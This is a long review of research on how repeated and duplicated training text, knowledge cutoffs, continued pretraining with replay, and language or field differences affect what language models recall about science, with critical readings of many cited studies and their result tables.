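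However, no developer of a general model would fill 80% of the training text with one field. In a further test on formal mathematics and code, Wang and Kanamori reduced that share while keeping the total at four billion tokens. A model with 50 million weights had a loss of 0.98 when it made 32 passes over the subject text and that text filled 80% of the mix. The loss fell to 0.75 with 16 passes and a 40% share, and was the same with 8 passes and a 20% share. Beyond a certain point, web pages were at least as useful as further repeats, even for predicting text from the subject.

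*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five science models from Meta with 125 million to 120 billion weights, each trained for about 4.25 passes over its training data. The 120-billion-weight model is the largest in any of this evidence. Loss on new text kept falling through four passes at every size. At the start of the fifth pass, the largest model's loss rose on every source, and the team stopped training. By then, the repeated text had not reduced its scores on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks.

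This is good evidence that a large model can be trained on the same papers four times without obvious harm. Taylor and colleagues did not run a comparison with fresh text, so the repeats may have been less useful than new papers would have been. They suggest that either careful selection or the nature of scientific writing made the text suitable for repetition, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

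### Versions, boilerplate and review articles

The Galactica and PubMed experiments repeated whole collections of papers, but none varied how many versions of the same paper a collection contained. Any conclusion about preprints and journal articles therefore has to come from less direct evidence.

A few undetected versions of a paper probably do little harm on their own. The paper on superconducting films may appear three times in *Olmo 3*'s training data, which is within the range that most subjects tolerated. Problems are more likely when developers also repeat data deliberately. Kandpal and colleagues used two of their sources of papers six times each, so a paper that remained in both would have appeared twelve times.

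Undetected copies also change the balance of a collection. If a tenth of its papers have a second version of similar length, those papers make up 18% of the tokens, and four passes would show the model each of them eight times. A developer who counts only passes would not notice. The duplicated papers would also come disproportionately from fields such as physics and computer science, where researchers post far more preprints than historians do.

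Copies of test text in the training data can also make a model look better than it is. Wang and Kanamori tested models on new encyclopedia text and on text that overlapped heavily with the training data. After one pass, a model with 35 million weights had a loss 0.13 lower on the overlapping text, and after 48 passes the gap was 0.55. A test set of journal articles would be similarly misleading if the training data contained their preprints.

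Boilerplate is different because it consists of short passages that appear in many papers, such as funding notices, ethics statements and standard descriptions of software. A 130-token notice in 100,000 papers adds up to 13 million tokens, a negligible part of the 805 billion tokens of science PDFs in Olmo 3's mix. The main effect is likely to be memorisation. Deleting every repeated string of 50 tokens, as Lee and colleagues did, would remove such notices, but it would also remove useful descriptions of methods.

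Review articles restate findings from other papers, usually in new words and alongside related results. Kazdan and colleagues' theory predicts that a strong model will learn less from each restatement than from a new finding. But reviews also explain how findings fit together and sometimes identify those that later work has contradicted. The gains from rewritten papers suggest that such explanations are useful to a model, and there is no comparable evidence that removing reviews would help.

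Aggressive removal of repeated text could harm small fields and languages the most. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that developers could use results like theirs to justify deleting useful text in these fields and languages merely because it looks repetitive. If some genuine articles are deleted along with the copies, a collection with millions of medical papers can still cover its subject well, but a field with 28,000 papers could lose the only account of a finding.

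## Training experiments that add newer text to a finished model

Old copies of a text also affect how up to date a model is. Suppose physicists correct the critical temperature of a superconducting film from 39 to 36 kelvin, and the training data contains nine passages with the old figure and one with the new. If the surrounding words are the same, the training loss is lowest when the model gives "39" a probability of 0.9. Such a model will usually repeat the old figure, even if the correction appeared long before its knowledge cutoff.

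Recent research is at a disadvantage for the same reason. By the time developers train a model, a finding from 2015 has appeared in reviews, textbooks and many later papers, while one from the month before the cutoff may appear only once. The stated cutoff is the date of the newest text, but the model's dependable knowledge can end much earlier.

### Measuring effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a text that best fits a model's predictions. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, then took these steps:

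1. Have the model predict the first 512 tokens of each version.
2. Convert the loss to perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), which is lower when the model predicts the text better.
3. Average the perplexities for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on the Pile, an open collection, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Pile's own copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its predictions fitted the 2019 articles best. Larger models had the same effective cutoff as smaller ones in the same family.

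To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for copies of the articles. New Common Crawl releases contained much old text, and deduplication had missed many slightly different versions. One model's developers had excluded Wikipedia's website, but the model still had an effective Wikipedia cutoff of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles. The Pile's developers had used their Wikipedia copy three times, which may have helped it outweigh older versions.

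This method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which companies often keep private. Researchers therefore test commercial models with questions about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in each model's scores. Scores for GPT-OSS-120B, which repaired the text in Darwin-Science, dropped at questions about September 2023, ten months before the cutoff that the paper lists as declared by OpenAI.

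Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops reflect separate stages of training. But four other models, from Moonshot, Mistral and Google, also had a drop within a week of Claude's first one. This is more likely to come from a change in the questions, or in the web text that all four companies use, than from all four ending a training stage in the same week.

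In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on financial facts, with 200 four-option questions for each month. They fitted a curve that starts high, falls in a straight line and levels off. The last column of the table gives the first month in which the curve is at its lower level.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | First month at the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
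| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 for some subjects | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

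A match between the last two columns is weak reassurance, because the model already does poorly on the month its developer names. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on facts from February, when guessing would give 25%. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the model's training data runs until July 2025, so the last months of text added little knowledge that could be measured with these questions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both reliable knowledge and training data.

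The decline can also be gradual. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores began to fall in October 2025 and took eight months to reach the lower level. A model's knowledge can extend past its stated cutoff date, as GPT-5.6 Sol's seems to. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore recommends treating the release date as the only firm limit on what a model knows.

Wikipedia articles and financial facts do not show when a model's knowledge of soil science or virology ends. The date probably differs between fields. In *FinCutBench*, Haiku 5.5 reached the lower level in March 2026 on market prices but in August on economic policy.

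### Continued pretraining, forgetting and replay

Continued pretraining is the most direct way to update a model's stored knowledge. It resumes next-token training from the finished weights:

1. The developer collects text from after the cutoff.
2. The training program raises the learning rate from its low final value, at which the weights would hardly change.
3. The model trains on the new text with the same loss as before.
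4. The developer tests the model on both old and new knowledge.

Training a finished model on newer text risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sharp decline on earlier tasks after training on new ones. The same weights store many different facts, so a change that improves predictions about one paper can worsen predictions about others. During pretraining, the older text would soon reappear and correct the damage, but this can't happen if the training text contains only new papers.

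Replay mixes some of the older text back in. If r is its share of the tokens, the program minimises

training loss = (1 − r) × loss on new text + r × loss on old text

When r is zero, the loss on old text can rise without affecting the training. A higher r protects more of the old knowledge but leaves less computing for new text. Replay also requires the old text, or something similar, and most companies don't release their training data.

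Other methods limit how much training changes the weights that matter most for old knowledge, or leave the original weights fixed and train small added matrices (LoRA). According to *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), continued training in any form is expensive, gives little control over which facts change, and is impossible for outsiders if a company does not give access to the weights.

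### Updating six models with newer web pages

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested whether ordinary web text can update a model without damaging it. They used six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Five had a cutoff of December 2023, and Gemma 3 1B had one of August 2024. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and from crawls made after each model's cutoff, up to June 2025.

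The questions came from Daily Oracle, which uses a language model to turn daily news into true/false and four-option questions. The main score, macro-F1, measures how accurately a model uses each answer option and averages the results. A model that answers "true" to everything therefore scores badly even if most of the statements are true. The table shows the change in macro-F1 and the share of older true/false questions on which the answer changed.

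| Model | Macro-F1, newer questions | Macro-F1, older questions | Older true/false: wrong to right | Older true/false: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.09 | +0.06 | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.07 | +0.04 | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.04 | +0.02 | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.02 | 0.00 | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | 7.7% | 10.2% |

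On average, scores rose by 0.043 on newer questions and 0.027 on older ones. For most models, Öncel and colleagues report the score from the best of several learning rates, which makes small gains look slightly larger. When they retrained two of the models, scores changed by up to 0.015, so the gain for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance.

Training on 6 billion carefully selected tokens worked as well as training on a broader set of 40 billion for two of the three models compared, and the third scored only 0.02 higher with the larger set. Seven passes over the smaller set were no better than one. LoRA used less memory than full training but was no faster, and its scores came close to those of full training when the added matrices were large enough. On Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA raised the score on newer questions from 0.484 to 0.534, compared with 0.540 for full training.

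The average score over thirteen general tests changed by no more than 0.01 for every model, but scores on individual tests changed more. Both OLMo2 models lost six or seven points on a test of common sense, and OLMo2-7B lost four on basic arithmetic, while OLMo2-1B gained ten on a reading test. The stable average is good evidence that the training did not break the models, but a developer who cares about arithmetic would need to check it separately.

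### Did the models learn the news?

Two of the study's checks suggest that much of the 0.043 rise came from something other than the models learning new facts.

In the first check, Öncel and colleagues wrote questions from pages published after the last of the training text. No model could have read the answers, yet scores still rose by 0.028 on average, about two thirds of the main gain. The second check updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each with text from a later half-year:

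| Questions about | Before updating | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

The score on questions about early 2025 rose by 0.082 in total. Of this, 0.059 came from the first round, when the training text was at least six months older than the events. Adding text from early 2025 contributed only 0.013, which is within the variation between runs.

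Öncel and colleagues interpret gains on unseen events as a sign that the model's knowledge and reasoning fit the period better. This is partly plausible, because someone who has followed the news until December can guess better about January. But the models may also have become better at answering this kind of question. For Gemma 3 1B, macro-F1 on newer true/false questions rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while the share of correct answers rose only from 56% to 60%. Much of the gain in macro-F1 came from the model using "true" and "false" more evenly.

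This also affects how to interpret the comparison between 6 and 40 billion tokens. If the questions mostly measure general familiarity with the period, a small sample of text would be enough. A test of specific findings might show a clear advantage for the larger set, because a model can't learn a fact that appears in only one document if the sample leaves that document out.

### The claim of no catastrophic forgetting

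Average scores can hide losses, because a model that forgets 100 answers and learns 120 appears to have improved by 20. Öncel and colleagues therefore also counted changes on individual questions:

net change = questions that went from wrong to right − questions that went from right to wrong

OLMo2-7B's answers changed from wrong to right on 25.3% of the newer true/false questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%, a net gain of 12.2 points. Across 191 trained versions of the models, those that gained more correct answers also lost more, at a rate of roughly 0.6 lost for each one gained. The team concludes that the models do forget answers to individual questions, but that the gains outweigh these losses.

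That conclusion is doubtful, because guessing makes the 13.1% very weak evidence of lost knowledge. OLMo2-7B answered only 54% of the newer true/false questions correctly before the update. It could hardly have known the answers, since the events happened after its cutoff, so most of its correct answers were lucky guesses. If a model guesses twice independently, on average a quarter of its answers change from right to wrong and another quarter from wrong to right, without any learning or forgetting.

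The older questions are a better test, but guessing affects them too. OLMo2-7B had 62% of the older true/false questions right at first. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.62, so k = 0.24

By this estimate, 38% of its answers were correct by luck, and the 9.3% that it lost could all have come from that group. The link between gains and losses would also be expected if larger changes to the weights reshuffle more guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) adjusts its measures of gain and loss for chance and covers almost 30 combinations of model and further training.

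Net changes are more reliable because chance gains and losses roughly cancel out. On older multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 1B lost 1.0 point and Llama 3.2 3B lost 2.6, so there was some forgetting, but it was far from catastrophic. The figures for OLMo2-7B are less certain because its question-by-question results give a net gain of 16.7 points on older true/false questions, while the study's separate accuracy scores give a gain of only 7.

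The larger problem is replay, because the "new" text contained a great deal of old text. FineWeb-Edu removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, and only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. Common Crawl had visited the rest before, and many of those pages were probably unchanged. Öncel and colleagues give this overlap as the main reason older knowledge survived. They argue that developers would update a model this way in practice, which is fair for web crawls. But no run left out the revisited pages, so the experiment can't show how much older knowledge would survive without them.

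*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) attributes catastrophic forgetting to further training on new data alone. Its remedy was to add dates to the original training text. The model could then be updated to match one retrained from scratch, using a thirtieth of the training steps and without losing older knowledge.

### Memorising an update without using it

A scientific update often contradicts something the model has already learned. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, tested this case with invented news, which could not have been in any model's training data. GPT-4o wrote a plausible change for each of 1,000 subjects, such as companies, people and places, and five articles reporting each change. Li and Goyal then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these articles mixed with real news about the same subjects, with 1% replay.

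After ordinary continued pretraining, Llama chose the new fact 17% of the time and the old one 67% when the options included both, even if it could reason before answering. Li and Goyal then placed a passage of the model's own writing about the subject before each training article, to link the new fact to what the model already associated with the subject. With this change, Llama chose the new fact 45% of the time, about as often as the old one. However, when they examined 100 of the recollections behind correct answers, only 35% were free of invented details.

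The models did far worse when a question required them to apply the new fact. For example, a model might learn that the clothing chain H&M has left Russia but still recommend its shops to someone in Moscow. Li and Goyal wrote 60 such indirect questions about updates that both models could identify when asked directly. Depending on the method, the answers reflected the new fact 0.3% to 3.0% of the time and the old one 78% to 85% of the time.

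Sixty questions are too few to rank the methods, but the gap between old and new facts is too large to be due to chance. The questions are deliberately hard, since they don't name the subject that has changed. Larger models that reason at length might detect more of the conflicts, but the study did not test any. Still, the result suggests that asking a model only for the updated fact is not a sufficient test, because it could give the corrected critical temperature of the superconducting film and still recommend the film for a device that operates at 38 kelvin.

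### The order of the original training text

Developers usually shuffle their training text. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, asked whether ordering it by date would make later updates easier. They invented 25,000 people with attributes such as a university and an employer, some of which changed between 2000 and 2024. They then trained models with 110 million to 682 million weights on yearly records of these people, in chronological or shuffled order.

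In one experiment, each model was updated by training a LoRA adapter on one changed fact until the new value became more probable than the old one. Models first trained on records in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than models trained on shuffled records. When the records had no dates, the largest model needed 49 steps if it had seen them in order and 118 if they had been shuffled.

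The number of steps follows from how far the model has to move and how quickly it moves:

steps ≈ D ÷ (η × A × g)

D is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new values, η is the learning rate, and g is the size of the first gradient. A is a constant that Zhao and Zhu fitted once for all their models. For the pair above, the chronological model's gap was 1.10 times as large as the other model's, but its gradient was 2.40 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that the chronological model needs 46% as many steps, and it actually needed 42%.

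The models trained in chronological order updated faster and answered questions about the latest records well, but they did poorly on earlier years. The shuffled models did well on all years. In chronological training, consecutive records of a person usually agree, so the model can predict the person's employer without using the year. It learns the current employer and overwrites it when the records change.

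Zhao and Zhu avoided most of this loss by shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in order, which still cut the number of steps by 16% to 44%. They also briefly trained Gemma 2 9B, a model already trained on real text, on records about people. The original model needed 1.3 times as many steps per update as the version trained on ordered recent records, and the version trained on shuffled ones needed 1.8 times as many. Extra training in the usual shuffled order therefore made later updates slower than no extra training.

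These results are promising for facts that have one current value, such as an employer or the address of a web service. Most scientific findings don't simply replace earlier ones. A measurement from 1998 may still be the best available, and a new paper may limit an older claim to certain conditions without overturning it. A model that readily overwrites its latest knowledge might also lose a correct finding after training on a weak new paper.

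### From news to papers

None of these studies trained a model on papers in order of publication. *ScienceMeter*, a test of scientific updates covered later, comes closest. The evidence is better that scientific text changes enough to make updating worthwhile. Öncel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, in which models predicted news and scientific text less well the further it was from their training period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds the same for web text, and shows that predictions worsen more when a model trained on older text is tested on newer text than the other way round.

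A developer who continued pretraining on a year of new papers would lose two advantages of the web experiment. Many outlets report the same news story, while a typical finding appears in one paper and perhaps its preprint. New papers also include nothing like the revisited web pages, so the developer would have to add replay. They could use older papers, but some contain claims that the update is supposed to correct, and replay would reinforce those claims.

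A useful experiment would test the model with three sets of free-form questions, whose answers are much harder to guess than those to true/false questions. The first set would cover findings in the new papers. The second would cover findings published after the last training text, to measure how much of any gain comes from familiarity with the field. The third would cover older findings that are still valid. Öncel and colleagues trained on a single machine with eight graphics cards, so many university groups could run this kind of test on models of similar size.

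## Tests of what models recall across fields and languages

Recent studies have tested models' stored knowledge by asking for references, researchers' coauthors, or answers to the same science question in several languages. Models do better on well-known work and usually in widely used languages, but the reasons are much less certain.

### Which papers models can name

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-tier commercial models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for references in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and language AI. Each field had 25 or 26 topics, such as the seismic design of steel frames. One prompt was for the most important papers on a topic, and another was for significant advances since 2020. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed.

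Naser looked up all 69,557 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Each reference was scored out of 100 on how well its title (60% of the score), authors (20%) and year (20%) matched a database record, and those scoring 80 or above counted as confirmed.

| | Confirmed references, range across models | Wider literature, according to Naser |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is open access | 77.3% to 91.8% | 50% to 55% |
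| Median number of citations | 359 to 1,132 | 50 to 100 |

These figures suggest that models mostly recall free and famous papers, but Naser gives no source for either baseline. Half of the recall prompts also asked for the most important papers, and good answers to those would be highly cited papers anyway.

A more serious problem is that many of the references probably did not come from memory. Naser could not confirm 74.1% of the references to recent work or 55.0% of those to classic work, but the overall figure is only 41.7%, so it must include other references. The only other prompts that produced references gave the model a list of candidate papers and asked it to choose five. The audit's totals allow for 606 such prompts per model, enough for 3,030 references. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references, so up to 85% of them could have come from the supplied lists. It also had the highest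 open-access share, which may therefore reflect the lists more than the model's memory.

The audit's rates of invented references, from 11.4% to 56.8%, are probably too high. Many references scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser checked 75 of these, 71 were real. Counting them as real lowers the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Naser also concludes that models do not invent references unless asked for them, but the control prompt told the models not to cite anything.

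The share of unconfirmed references was lowest in language AI (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%). Naser attributes this gap to AI researchers posting their papers on arXiv while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. That is plausible, but paywalls alone are unlikely to explain the wider gap that *GhostCite* (2026) found within computer science, where preprints are common. On average, models invented 28.8% of references in computation and language and 80.2% in digital libraries.

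Citation counts may explain more of the variation in recall. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), GPT-4.1 produced 100 references across twenty areas of computer science. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, and above about 1,000 citations the model reproduced the bibliographic details almost word for word. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that averages by area mix papers with very different citation counts, and that areas with landmark papers score higher. With about five references per area, these samples are too small to separate the effects of area and citation count.

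### Which researchers models can name

A study of coauthor lists separates the two better. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, selected 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions. For each combination of discipline and region, they drew about ten people from the most-cited quarter and ten from the least-cited quarter. They then asked three open models for each person's main coauthors and calculated

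recall score = listed coauthors whose surname the model gave ÷ coauthors listed in the database

The table gives the average score for highly cited researchers, followed by the score for little-cited ones.

| Model | Compared with OpenAlex | Compared with Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 and 0.35 | 0.21 and 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 and 0.35 | 0.15 and 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 and 0.32 | 0.12 and 0.06 |

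The OpenAlex scores are probably inflated, especially for highly cited researchers. OpenAlex lists an average of 172 coauthors per person and Google Scholar lists 15, but Kalhor and Mashhadi divided by whichever number was smaller. A long list contains many common surnames, so a guess has a good chance of matching someone. The matching was also loose, and treated "Wang" and "Yang" as the same name. With nearly exact matching, DeepSeek R1's OpenAlex scores fall to 0.33 and 0.10. The gap between the two groups remains under every setting, so the main finding holds.

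The true gap may be larger, because Kalhor and Mashhadi removed answers in which a model declined to respond or gave a list with no support in the databases. The averages imply that about 70% of Llama 4 Scout's remaining answers were about highly cited researchers, so it must have failed more often on other researchers.

*Remembering unequally* (2026), the journal version in *EPJ Data Science*, reports more balanced results for clinical medicine and parts of Africa, but the evidence for these exceptions is weak. Compared with Google Scholar, DeepSeek R1 showed no clear gap in clinical medicine or sub-Saharan Africa, and Mixtral showed none in clinical medicine or North Africa. Compared with OpenAlex, both models had a significant gap in every discipline and region. Llama 4 Scout had a significant gap in sub-Saharan Africa with either database. Each region has only about 200 researchers, so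 a nonsignificant difference does not show equal treatment. Such a result could also mean that a model recalls even the region's prominent researchers poorly.

### The same questions in several languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is the largest current comparison of languages. It contains more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, each with an English translation. Some questions cover universal knowledge, such as physical laws and mathematics, and others cover local knowledge that appears mainly in sources from one region. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

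| Model | Universal, original language | Universal, English | Local, original language | Local, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

The two open models with the lowest scores do worse on universal questions when the questions are not in English. The science is the same in both versions, so the likely cause is a poor command of the language. The three commercial models do slightly better in the original language, probably because GPT-5.5 translated the questions and not all the translations were checked.

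The universal questions can serve as a control for translation errors. Gemini's advantage in the original language is 11.9 points on local questions and 5.6 on universal ones, a difference of 6.3 points. The difference is 6.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. These models therefore seem to recall local knowledge somewhat better in the local language. Romanou and colleagues also found that on 13.6% of the questions about particular places, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Such questions were especially common for Ghana and Nigeria. Missing training text is the most likely reason, although some of the questions may contain mistakes.

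Smaller tests on science exams show a similar divide between models. In *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), which uses an Indian engineering entrance exam, leading models answered 67% to 79% of questions correctly in both English and Hindi, while open models answered 2% to 36% correctly. On the illustrated problems in *Sci-Rho* (2026), smaller open models lost the most accuracy in Swahili. The effect of language also differs between models. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), which covers six Indian languages, one Qwen model scored 24.9 points lower than in English, while Gemma 3 27B scored 2.7 points higher on one set of science questions.

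A model can score about the same in two languages but answer different questions correctly in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Accuracy in the two languages was equivalent to within five points, but each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language. Some of those answers might also have changed if the models had taken the test twice in the same language.

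Errors in translated tests can also create score gaps between languages that are unrelated to training. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines such errors and reports that GPT-5 scored 17.6% lower in French than in English on a task that models had nearly solved in English. French text is so common online that a shortage of it is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Learning the same new fact in different languages

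Exam results depend on the text a model was trained on. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, controlled for this by teaching models 100 invented facts about a future world. They used ten languages that are common online and seven that are rare, including Tamil, Zulu and Turkmen. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

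| What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of learning | About 80% correct after three training passes in common languages and eight in rare ones |
| Final accuracy | Over 90% in common languages and about 80% in rare ones |
| Transfer | After training in English, 97% correct in English and 19% in Zulu |
| Conflicting facts in English and Turkmen | On average, 70.2% of answers followed the English version |

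A fourth comparison introduced false answers to common-sense questions, and the models resisted these better in common languages. The same facts appeared the same number of times in every language, so uneven coverage or repetition of those facts can't explain the gaps. But Google Translate produced the other language versions, so clumsy wording may account for part of the disadvantage in rare languages.

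### Four explanations for a wrong answer

A model may fail to recall a finding because the finding was missing from its training text or appeared too few times. It may also have learned the finding in another language. Post-training, in which developers teach a model how to respond, may have made it guess or decline too often. These four causes can produce wrong answers that look the same.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the start of the Wikipedia passage it came from, then tested recall by asking for the fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they couldn't reason first. Rare facts were stored almost as often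 as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for rare facts.

A wrong answer about an obscure topic is therefore weak evidence that the text was missing from the training data. The test somewhat exaggerates how often models store facts they can't recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Wikipedia facts are also copied far more widely than the results of a typical paper.

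Evidence on transfer between languages comes from models with known training text. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into the pretraining text of bilingual models. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated

value of the other language = accuracy gained per appearance in the other language ÷ accuracy gained per appearance in the question's language

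In a model with 360 million weights, an appearance in English or Arabic was worth 0.9% of an appearance in the other language. In a model with 7 billion weights, it was worth 5.9%, or about one-seventeenth. Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, and found no transfer between them. Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, so that both languages shared tokens, raised the figure for the smaller model to 12.6%. Separate tokens therefore explain much of the weak transfer between the languages, but not all of it.

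In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed facts from the training data. They continued pretraining a small English model on Persian web text, then tested it in Persian with five possible answers per fact.

| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Full collection | 46.6% |
| All sentences naming the tested subjects removed | 32.4% |
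| A similar amount of unrelated text removed | 47.2% |

About two thirds of the gain disappeared when the Persian text no longer mentioned the facts' subjects, so at most the remaining third could have come from English. Facts about Persian culture hardly transferred, and their subjects were about 690 times rarer in the English text than the subjects of general facts.

Barriers between languages seem less rigid in larger models trained beyond pretraining. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked models such as GPT-5 each question ten times in several languages. In 90% to 95% of cases, answers in the second language centred on the same response as in the original language but varied more. Combining repeated answers improved transfer by up to 12 points. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also recovered facts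 by routing questions through other languages, without changing the model. Gaber and colleagues tested much smaller models that had only completed pretraining, so their results may overstate the barrier in today's best models.

There is the least evidence on the effect of later training. In Naser's audit, the share of unconfirmed references rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser suggests that changes in either the training text or later training could explain the rise, but can't tell which. Testing one open model before and after its later training would be more informative.

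A single experiment could separate all four explanations. Researchers would write abstracts of invented findings, each in one of two languages, and add zero to 100 copies of each to the pretraining text. They would test recall in both languages before and after the later training, using questions and unfinished abstracts.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The model recalls a finding after one copy but not after none | Missing text |
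| Recall keeps improving as copies are added in the same language | Low repetition |
| The model recalls a finding only in the language of its abstract | Weak transfer |
| The model recalls a finding before the later training but not after it | Later training |

This experiment is impossible with a finished commercial model. An easier alternative would be to compare paywalled and free papers from the same field and year with similar citation counts. If a model recalled the free papers much better, missing text would be the more likely cause.

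### Giving scarce text more weight

If low repetition is the problem, developers could give small fields a larger share of training. None of the studies described here did this for a scientific field and then tested recall of its findings. The closest example is a Tamil language model that Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026) describe in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*. Tamil made up 58% of the model's 50 billion training tokens. For an earlier version, the team repeated modern literary books 3.7 times and classical and cultural texts 5.3 times.

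The finished model translated into Tamil better than Sarvam-1, a model of similar size for ten Indian languages and English, scoring 56.9 against 49.2 on overlap with human translations. Its main weakness was still factual knowledge, which is understandable because 98% of the text first assembled for the earlier version was web pages, and repeating them can't add facts they lack. Kumaresan and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model with less Tamil, so the benefit of giving Tamil extra weight is unknown.

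Continued pretraining in a language has clearer results. In Oji and colleagues' experiment, training on the full Persian collection raised accuracy in Persian by 20.6 points and lowered accuracy in English by only 2.6. The training data also included older English text, with about 12% as many tokens as the Persian text, which probably limited the loss. But most of the gain came from text about the tested subjects, so a developer who wants a model to recall Iranian research would have to include that research.

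### Training on machine-translated papers

If one appearance in English improves recall in Arabic only a few percent as much as one appearance in Arabic, training on an Arabic translation of an English paper could greatly improve answers in Arabic. Earlier experiments suggested that strong models treat translations partly as copies, but recall in the second language may depend on having such a copy.

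*TransBERT* (2026) provides some support. Its developers trained a French life-science model on 36.4 gigabytes of machine-translated text and achieved state-of-the-art results on a French benchmark. The model is designed for further training on tasks such as classifying text and finding names, so the results provide little evidence about whether it can recall findings from the papers. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) used the same approach with educational web pages, producing a collection in ten languages, including Swahili and Welsh. It translated each sentence separately, so the same technical term could be translated in several ways within a document.

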